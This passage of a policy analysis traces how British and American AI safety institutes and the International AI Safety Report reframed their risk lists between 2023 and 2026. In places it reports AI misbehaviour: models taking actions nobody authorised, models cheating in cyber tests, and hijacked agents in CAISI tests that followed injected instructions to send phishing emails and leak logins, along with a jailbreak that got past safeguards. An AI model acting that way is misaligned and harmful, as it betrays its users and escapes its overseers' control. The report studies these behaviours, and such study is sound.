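The table compares the founding plan with the October 2024 priorities and the research agenda the institute published in May 2025, three months after the renaming.

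| Harm | Plan, November 2023 | Priorities, October 2024 | Agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, under autonomous systems | Listed, with further teams on control and alignment |
| Weak safeguards | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Listed | Listed | Listed, under human influence |
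| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Privacy | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Crimes such as fraud | Cybercrime only | Part of societal impacts | Separate team |
| Jobs and the economy | Ministerial foreword only | Grants only | Listed, under societal resilience |

Freedom of speech is missing from the table because it was never on the institute's list. The closest subjects were disinformation and manipulation, and the institute kept studying how AI influences people, so Kyle's promise not to focus on freedom of speech didn't end any known project. He may have wanted to reassure people in Britain or Washington who feared that a safety institute would police opinions, but none of the documents gives his reason for mentioning it.

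### What the staff worked on afterwards

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other teams looked for solutions in safeguards, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (preventing damage from systems that are not aligned).

Societal resilience was "a new research activity for 2025". The team planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, and to look for large-scale dangers such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets, failures in critical infrastructure and changes in the labour market. In the 2023 plan, societal impacts included discrimination and breaches of privacy, which typically harm particular people, while the new team was mostly concerned with disruption to institutions and the economy. The work narrowed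 in that respect, but it also expanded to cover jobs, which Donelan had warned about in 2023 without giving the institute any work on them.

The institute had asked whether AI career advice differed by class and sex. A year later, its human influence team planned to study whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing. The subject was almost the same, but the plan no longer included the question about fairness.

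In mid-2025 the AI Security Institute was still advertising for someone to lead the criminal misuse team's work. For the team's early tests, staff and government partners wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a much larger set. They put these to several models, and a language model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model complies, but not whether its answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would. The institute acknowledged that its tests had so far used only text and single questions, and planned studies comparing people who had AI with people who had only a search engine.

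Ministers described the institute's work to Parliament more narrowly than the institute's own agenda did. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, answered a question headed "AI Security Institute" by listing cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. She repeated a sentence from the agenda almost word for word but left out the work on societal resilience and human influence that the agenda goes on to describe. Ministers' statements therefore make it seem that the institute dropped more of its work than it did.

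Another way to check is to compare the institute's blog posts from before and after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 of them from before the renaming. Sorting them by main subject from their titles and one-line summaries requires some judgement. For example, a post about models that cheat in cyber tests could count as cyber or as autonomy, and here it counts as autonomy.

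| Main subject of post | Before the renaming | Rest of 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry, biology and other science | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards and the security of models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Autonomy, control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Influence on people and effects on society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
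| General tests, methods, tools and announcements | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

The institute kept publishing posts about people and society, including a study of voters who used chatbots for political information, a pilot study of AI and workplace productivity, and research on why models flatter their users. Their share of the posts with a specific subject fell from two of seven before the renaming to four of 28 in 2026, but seven posts are too few to establish a trend. The clearest change is the increase in posts about cyberattacks, which came about a year after the renaming. No post was mainly about cyberattacks in the first ten months after Kyle put "security" in the name.

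No title in the list mentions bias, even from when the institute was testing for it, because it published those results in a post about its general approach. The list also shows little of the institute's chemical and biological work, much of which it keeps secret. In its 2025 agenda, the institute declined to give details of its research on dual-use science.

The pace of testing also looks steady. The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports more than 30 by December 2025. Beaumont, the institute's director, also wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". That conflicts with Kyle's claim that the work would stay the same, but Beaumont had joined only a few months earlier and did not say which work had stopped.

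### Grants, staff and money

The institute's grants show how it valued different risks better than its blog does, because it had to choose between applicants. In October 2024 it invited proposals on "systemic AI safety", its term for risks to society from the way people deploy AI. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* suggested misinformation, critical infrastructure and labour market changes as topics. More than 300 applicants responded.

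The institute announced the 20 winners on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, outside reviewers and a panel assessed the proposals, but the institute made the final selection. It gave up to £200,000 each to projects on disinformation during security incidents, risk training for union workers, and the use of AI in public services. Two more projects studied privacy, one in models that can work out where someone took a photograph and the other in wearable devices that use AI. So the renamed institute still funded research on harms outside its list of threats, although none of the 20 project titles mentions bias. The institute then closed the scheme to new applicants.

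The institute's next scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and matched the new name more closely. The UK government said the fund would focus on areas critical to national security, such as the misuse of AI.

Much more money went to alignment. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Grants could reach £1 million, five times the limit for the systemic safety scheme. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of them, including work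 on making AI training more predictable and an economics study of incentives that could keep AI systems under control.

None of this depends on a criminal or a hostile state, so the Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would cover only harms with "a clear perpetrator" did not come true. But the institute changed its plans for another round of the programme. In February 2026 it said that applications would open that summer, but it later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason but promised other academic grants.

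The institute also grew. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024, and the AI Security Institute's *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who led the societal impacts work in 2024, became research director. His promotion suggests that ministers did not want the institute to abandon societal questions entirely.

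The government has also committed longer-term funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the same figure for the four years from 2026–27. Spread evenly, that is £60 million a year, which is slightly less than the current budget but doesn't suggest the government is abandoning the institute. Neither source divides the money by type of risk, so it is unclear from the budget whether security work gained at the expense of social research.

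### Growth, Anthropic and Washington

The UK institute moved away from bias before the events of February 2025, so those events can explain the name, the public exclusion of bias and the timing better than the research. The evidence for each suggested cause is uneven.

*The growth agenda* is the best documented explanation. The government said in its press release that the renamed institute would boost public confidence in AI, so that more businesses would use it and the economy would grow. The institute's £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to get economic benefits from AI. But growth doesn't explain why the institute had to drop bias, because a minister who wants growth can also fund research on social risks. Tom Quinn of the news site Digit reported that when Kyle launched the grants for that research in October 2024, he described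 his focus as "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country". The institute argued then that tackling social risks would build public confidence, and five months later the government used almost the same argument for the Challenge Fund.

*The agreement with Anthropic* came in the same press release as the new name. The government's Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, was responsible for it. The two sides would explore how AI could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. Meyer reported that the government would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations to infer how people use the company's AI model, Claude, at work. He found no financial terms. The government said it wanted similar deals with other companies.

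No public document links the agreement to the exclusion of bias. The institute still has a possible conflict of interest, because it tests Anthropic's models while the government courts the company. But in 2026 it still published unwelcome results, reporting that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken actions that nobody had authorised. The agreements may also help the institute a little, since it has no legal power to demand access. Beaumont wrote that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with it.

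The case that relations with Washington influenced the change rests mostly on inference. Meyer thought the new mission "appears to be" part of a strategy of following Trump, and pointed to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. Documented evidence is limited. Kyle praised American companies in his statement to Parliament, and the institute's 2025 agenda named the US government as one of the main audiences for its findings. The institute had been testing models jointly with its US counterpart since 2024, so the agenda may only reflect that existing relationship. No published document shows an American official asking for the change.

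Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out a similar coincidence in July 2025, when the fund was announced a week after the White House had called for similar funding. Britain can hardly have recruited the fund's nine named partners in a week, so the White House's call probably didn't cause it. But the call does suggest that, by then, Britain could fund alignment research and still please Washington.

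In its May 2025 agenda, the institute said that its programme had changed in response to AI capabilities and risks, "as well as government and international priorities". It therefore acknowledged fairly openly that both evidence and politics had played a part, but it did not say which changes were due to which.

### Who took on bias and privacy

Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias now, and had received no reply when his article appeared. Kyle answered on 24 February by pointing to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on checking AI products, but neither is known to involve access to models before release.

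Ministers later relied more on regulators. In November 2024 the institute had described government plans to put it on a statutory footing. When an MP asked about statutory powers for it in July 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark said, in an answer also headed "AI Security Institute", that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. This approach is reasonable for an employer whose hiring software rejects women, because the regulator can examine the employer's decisions. It works less well for a bias in the underlying model. A bank, a hospital and a recruiter might all use that model, and each regulator would see only its own part of the problem, after it had already harmed people.

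The government was also changing the priorities of another research body that might have worked on bias. In 2023 it had named the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, among the organisations whose work on societal impacts the new institute would build on. Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that Kyle wrote to its chair in July 2025 to propose shifting its focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability". So within five months of saying that others would deal with bias, Kyle was asking a second public research institute to concentrate on security. His request makes the promised division of labour less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the Turing Institute stopped its work on fairness.

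No public document names a body that took over testing unreleased models for bias. For bias, political retreat fits the evidence better than specialisation, even though the institute had given sensible reasons for specialising. The evidence is less clear for privacy, because the institute funded two privacy projects after it was renamed.

The reliance on regulators came under pressure in May 2026 over a harm much closer to the institute's new remit. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's tests before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a minister had just told another MP that regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let the government bring unregulated chatbots under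 rules on illegal content. Dodds was instead asking whether anyone should have to vet a model before its release. The institute can't require such vetting for any harm, including those on its list.

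## Did the US institute drop risks in 2025 or redescribe them?

In 2025 the US institute dropped some risks, redescribed others and added new ones. The mandate that Howard Lutnick gave it in June left out harms to individual rights, such as discrimination. It kept cyber, chemical and biological misuse but described them as security problems instead of safety problems. Most of the new risks concerned China. Lutnick wanted the institute to find out how capable Chinese models were, how many people were adopting them, and whether anything malicious was hidden in them.

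### The months before the new mandate

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute, which was founded to support the order's duties, survived the repeal. For more than four months afterward, it had projects left over from the Biden years but no new mandate.

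Its staff also had reason to fear for their jobs. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs imminently, and described the institute as "gutted". An office only fifteen months old was especially exposed to such cuts. Fortune (2025) pointed out the next day that the expected cuts didn't fit Lutnick's stated views, since he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks before. It is unclear how many people the institute lost, but it kept or rebuilt enough of its staff to compare seven models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by the end of September.

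Outside researchers also noticed a change. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the president's directive to expunge "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. NIST is not known to have explained publicly what it told them, but the wording of its agreements with partners changed. In 2023, NIST invited organisations to join a research consortium to promote "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use", and more than 280 joined. In 2026, it asked them to sign an amendment. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the only sentence members may use to describe their work in public, which now refers to "innovative and secure" AI.

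An agreement like this controls what partners say more than what they study. The consortium's research groups are better evidence of whether risks were dropped, and they don't suggest that NIST simply removed them. NIST announced six groups when it relaunched the consortium in May 2026. One group, which has "bias" in its name, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. Bias and misinformation are therefore still research subjects at NIST, but this research protects analysts rather than job applicants or voters. A second group is developing tools for a separate NIST programme on the risks and impacts of AI.

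NIST also said it was "restarting" the consortium's chemical and biological security group, so the group's work had lapsed, at least for a while, even though Lutnick had named the subject as a priority. Nobody in the administration had objected to the subject, and the most likely cause of the gap is general disruption. When the work stopped is hard to establish because the consortium never made its meetings or results public, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

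### What "demonstrable risks" covers

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the renamed institute. Three of them continue earlier work:

- writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards
- making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models
- coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies

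The other three are new:

- comparing American and adversary AI, and tracking the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- looking for security flaws, foreign influence and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The institute is to test models for capabilities that may pose risks to national security, and within that area it "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These three fields are examples, so other demonstrable risks could also qualify. Lutnick did not define "demonstrable".

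A "demonstrable" risk could be one that has already caused harm somewhere, or one where a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone has used it. Lutnick's examples fit the second meaning better. They include chemical weapons, and in June 2025 no publicly known chemical attack had depended on help from AI, so a laboratory demonstration must be enough for a risk to count.

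A measured hacking skill clearly qualifies. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that the US and UK institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second, the model attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Even here, the testers demonstrated a capability but had to infer the harm, because the network had no active defenders and they had deliberately built in a way through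 it.

*A biased hiring model* is easier to demonstrate. A tester can give the model the same CV many times, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often it recommends an interview for each name. The result is also closer to the real harm than a simulated network intrusion is, because the unfair rejection is itself the harm. Bias is therefore demonstrable in either sense of the word. The limit to national security excludes it, though the word "demonstrable" could lead readers to think officials left it out for lack of evidence.

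*A loss of control that nobody has yet observed* may or may not count under Lutnick's wording. It doesn't count if the harm must already have happened. If a capability is enough, testers can check for parts of it, such as whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself to other machines. The UK government planned such tests in 2023. A US official could cite Lutnick's wording either to fund them or to cancel them. The task concerning "covert, malicious behavior" doesn't settle the question, because it applies only to adversaries' systems. It plainly covers a Chinese model that hides its actions from users but not an American model that does the same, though a tester would look for much the same signs in both.

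In practice, then, the connection to national security and the nationality of the developer decide more cases than the strength of the evidence does.

Lutnick also complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had always been voluntary, and Trump had already repealed the order that made companies report safety data. This part of the statement criticized the Biden administration but did not change what the institute could do.

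### What Biden's officials had already started

In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategic vision for the institute. ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards, summarised the vision's scope in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) as the whole spectrum of risks, "including those to national security, public safety, and individual rights". Lutnick's six tasks include national security but do not mention public safety or individual rights.

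But the institute was already giving more weight to national security before Trump returned. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce, which it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members included the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Their job was to develop tests, assess risks together, and attack models on purpose to find weaknesses (red-teaming). The subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. NIST announced TRAINS two weeks after the presidential election, but it was carrying out a Biden White House memorandum on AI and national security.

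The US institute's agreements with developers also carried over from 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with the institute on ways to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and to reduce those risks. NIST planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Ten months later, Lutnick kept voluntary agreements among the institute's tasks but described the standards as an obstacle to innovators. The two officials disagreed about whether safety helps business, but both wanted government scientists to test the companies' models.

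The threat model did change in one respect. In November 2024, NIST wanted to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". The adversary here was someone who uses an American model to cause harm. In June 2025, Lutnick added a second kind of adversary, one who makes a model that Americans use. New evidence is a plausible explanation for this change. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, and many people did. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. It accused the company's app of sending users' data to China, and its model of covertly censoring information as Chinese law requires.

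The committee also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead over China at about three months, though others in the industry had claimed eighteen. Lutnick's mandate includes both this worry about competition and the separate worry that a model might harm its users.

| Subject | Before 2025 | Lutnick's mandate, June 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Part of TRAINS | Named as "demonstrable risks" | Redescribed as security |
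| Nuclear and radiological risks | Part of TRAINS | Not named | Back on the list in July 2025 |
| Discrimination and other harms to individual rights | In the 2024 vision | Not named | Dropped |
| Accidents that involve no attacker | Within public safety in the 2024 vision | Not named | Dropped as a stated aim |
| Hidden behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' models | Not a stated task | Named | New |
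| Adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | Not a stated task | Named | New |
| Regulation by foreign governments | Not a stated task | Named, as something to oppose | New, and not a risk from AI |

The entry on accidents is the least certain. An AI agent that deletes patient records by mistake has no attacker behind it and probably doesn't threaten the nation, so it falls outside the tests Lutnick described. The institute could still help prevent such mistakes through its general work on standards and measurement. By February 2026, NIST's list of the institute's publications included an initiative that aimed to let people adopt the next generation of AI "with confidence".

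### What the White House asked for in July

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the institute a longer list of jobs, none of which concerned individual rights. The institute was to test the most advanced models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which restored the two subjects Lutnick had not named. It was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence where Americans rely on adversaries' AI. Its more routine jobs were to write guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, hold meetings on evaluation twice a year, and help set technical standards for high-security data centres.

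The White House also wanted tests of whether Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. These are tests for bias, since they check whether a model's answers systematically favour one side. This is reasonable to measure, and the methods resemble those researchers use to find political or social bias in any model. American officials were still interested in biased answers, but had narrowed the question to whether the answers favoured Beijing.

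For American models, "bias" acquired another meaning. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order defines this as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". A hiring model is biased in the older sense if it treats equally qualified people unequally, but a developer who tries to correct that could conceivably be accused of adding bias in the new sense.

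The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. This suggests that the instruction was meant to signal a position and that nobody had checked it against the framework. Less than a year later, NIST itself used the word "misinformation" when it announced the research group on bias for intelligence analysts.

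Some of the plan went beyond weapons and China. It supported research on AI control and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed this support. Both subjects bear on loss of control, although the White House justified interpretability research by its usefulness in defence and national security.

### What the institute's tests of Chinese models found

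The institute, now called CAISI, published its first large evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It uses 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others that the institute built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

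The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In simulated offices, the institute tried to hijack AI agents by slipping them malicious instructions while they worked on a user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' login details. When the institute used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

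To test for political content, the institute asked the models 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's headline result was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that these narratives appeared in 5% of DeepSeek's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. DeepSeek's models repeated them more often, but about 19 in 20 of their English answers contained none.

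Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a broader conclusion than the tests support. The jailbreak result supports warning a company that wants to build a customer service agent on DeepSeek. The cost result has no bearing on danger, and it covers only one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar results.

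Later evaluations tested different things, as the table shows.

| Model | Published | Hacking skill | Hijacking of agents | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
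| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, cyber and biology | No | No |
| Kimi K3 (joint UK–US test) | July 2026 | Yes | No | Cyber only | No | No |

Hacking skill is the only subject in all five evaluations. None of them describes a separate test of whether a model can help with chemical weapons, although Lutnick had named those weapons in June 2025. The institute may have run such tests and kept the results secret. The first two evaluations include the political test that the White House had asked for, but the institute left it out of the three from 2026 and gave no reason.

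When CAISI did run the political test a second time, on Kimi K2 Thinking, the results varied by language. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. On one set of hacking problems, it solved 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and well below the 73.5% that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly about competition. To place all the models on one scale, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then calculates the chance of success from the gap between them. Hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics all count equally. By this measure V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.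 The institute committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good safeguard against picking ones that favour a particular side. Still, a model's score on maths problems belongs to Lutnick's new task of tracking the competition, and is not a risk in any sense officials used in 2024.

The cost result reversed the previous September's finding. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. An institute that existed only to promote American companies would probably not have published that result. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported another result favorable to a Chinese developer. The institute tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded.

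GLM-5.2 did worse on safeguards. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused to build working attacks when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in greater detail. The institute scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. So, like the UK institute's early tests on crime, this test measured whether the model would help, not how much uplift it gave. The institute also explained in the same report that users who run an open model such as GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The same applies to American open models, including one of the four in the first DeepSeek comparison.

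### How much continuity there was between the parties

Carson, ARI's president, said that the survival of the institute's "core mission" reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". Much of what happened next supports him. NIST reports that TRAINS kept growing under the institute's new name and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The institute still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models with its British partner. In a paper for a January 2026 hearing, the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) described it as a hub of technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Apart from the mention of foreign models, a Democratic official could have described the institute the same way in 2024.

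ARI went further and traced NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI back to Trump's first term, but the connection is weak. In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations manage risks. Writing it did not require NIST to test frontier models. In 2025 the White House wanted to delete references to diversity and climate change from the framework, so the two parties no longer agreed about its contents.

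Carson was right that the "core mission" continued if that mission was testing models for dangers to national security. The Trump administration kept and enlarged that work, which Biden's officials had built. But the 2024 vision also included individual rights alongside national security, and that part was dropped. Lutnick did not assign it to anyone else, as a government that was specialising would have done, though NIST's separate programme on risks and impacts may cover some of it. No official cited evidence for dropping it, and in July the White House replaced the old meaning of bias with a partisan one. Political retreat best explains the change for this group of harms.

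## How the list of risks changed between editions of the International AI Safety Report

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio's group cut the number of risks with their own section in the International AI Safety Report from thirteen to eight. The group removed the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. The first full edition, in January 2025, had covered the same thirteen risks as the interim report of May 2024. In February 2025, about a year before the report dropped its section on bias, the UK government announced that its AI institute would not focus on the subject. Staff at the institute help to run the report's secretariat.

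### The three full texts side by side

Seventy-five experts produced the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in about six months. It sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and both later editions kept those groups. A team of 96 worked on the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and more than 100 experts helped Bengio and colleagues with the second. The table gives the title of each section, with its length in brackets, counted in pages from the start of that section to the start of the next.

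| Group | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content (5) | AI-generated content and criminal activity (5) | Kept, renamed |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion (5) | Influence and manipulation (7) | Kept, renamed twice |
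| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence (7) | Cyberattacks (7) | Kept |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks (9) | Biological and chemical risks (7) | Kept, chemical weapons added in 2025 |
| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues (4) | Reliability challenges (5) | Kept, renamed |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias (8) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
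| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control (10) | Loss of control (8) | Kept |
| Systemic | Labour market risks | Labour market risks (9) | Labour market impacts (5) | Kept, shorter |
| Systemic | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide (4) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure (5) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
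| Systemic | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment (11) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy (5) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement (5) | No section | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy (7) | Added in 2026 |

The risks that remained on the list kept the same order in every edition. Fake content always came first, and jobs always came first among the systemic risks, so the order gives no sign of a change in priorities. The International AI Safety Report never merged two sections outright, although some material moved between them.

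The six removed sections filled 38 of the first edition's 87 pages on individual risks. The seven sections that were kept shrank from 49 pages to 44. The page designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that narrowing the scope mostly shortened the report rather than expanding its coverage of the remaining risks.

The interim report spent about a page on environmental risks. It estimated that if energy use kept tripling every year, the largest training run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, over half of what all US data centres used in 2022. Bengio promised more detail in the next report. The January 2025 edition gave the subject eleven pages, more than any other risk, but the edition a year later had no section on it.

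The second edition kept only part of the earlier material on privacy. It still covers fake sexual images, which the 2024 report had classed as both a privacy abuse and a harm from fake content, and lists them under criminal activity. It no longer has a section on models leaking personal details from their training data or helping someone work out private facts about a person. It also has no section on technical methods for protecting privacy, though both earlier texts did.

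The first edition linked copyright to safety. Bengio reported that companies were disclosing less about their training data because they feared lawsuits, which made it harder for outsiders to study the safety of their models. The second edition's summary still includes the problem of company secrecy but does not link it to copyright.

The section on market concentration had covered the risk that one fault could disrupt many banks or hospitals at once if they relied on the same few AI systems. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the 2026 forewords, described the new edition as covering "concentration of power" along with jobs and human autonomy, but only jobs and autonomy have sections.

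Criminal use of AI-generated content is still at the top of the list, but the heading now names the crime instead of the harm to the victim. The harms are much the same: scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Both full editions say that such cases are well documented but that there are no good figures on how common they are. The UK institute decided in 2025 to set up a criminal misuse team, and the new heading has a similar focus, but the contents barely changed, so this is weak evidence that the institute influenced the report.

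The second edition added a section on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. One of the main problems it covers is automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine recommends without checking it. The January 2025 edition had already discussed this under loss of control, as a reason why people might gradually stop supervising AI systems. The second edition also added early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the people who use AI companion apps become lonelier. Those apps had tens of millions of users by then.

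### What the writers became more confident about

The sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons changed more in their findings than in their titles. In May 2024 Bengio reported no "substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In January 2025 the report described attackers as "beginning to use" AI and the risks as "growing but currently limited". A year later Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminals and state-associated groups "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations".

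That is a clear increase in confidence that attackers use AI. The International AI Safety Report changed its position much less on whether attackers will gain more from AI than defenders. The 2024 edition reported no substantial evidence of a shift towards attackers, the 2025 edition called the effect "unclear", and the 2026 edition still called it "uncertain".

Between 2024 and 2026, the burden of proof on biological weapons shifted from showing that AI posed a danger to showing that it didn't. The interim report judged in 2024 that AI systems "do not present a clear current threat", because the few available studies had not shown that a model helped more than the internet did. It did not assess chemical weapons, for lack of research. The first edition added them and reported growing evidence that AI was lowering "some barriers" to both kinds of weapon, though its effect in the real world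 "remains unclear". The February 2026 summary emphasised that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices build such weapons.

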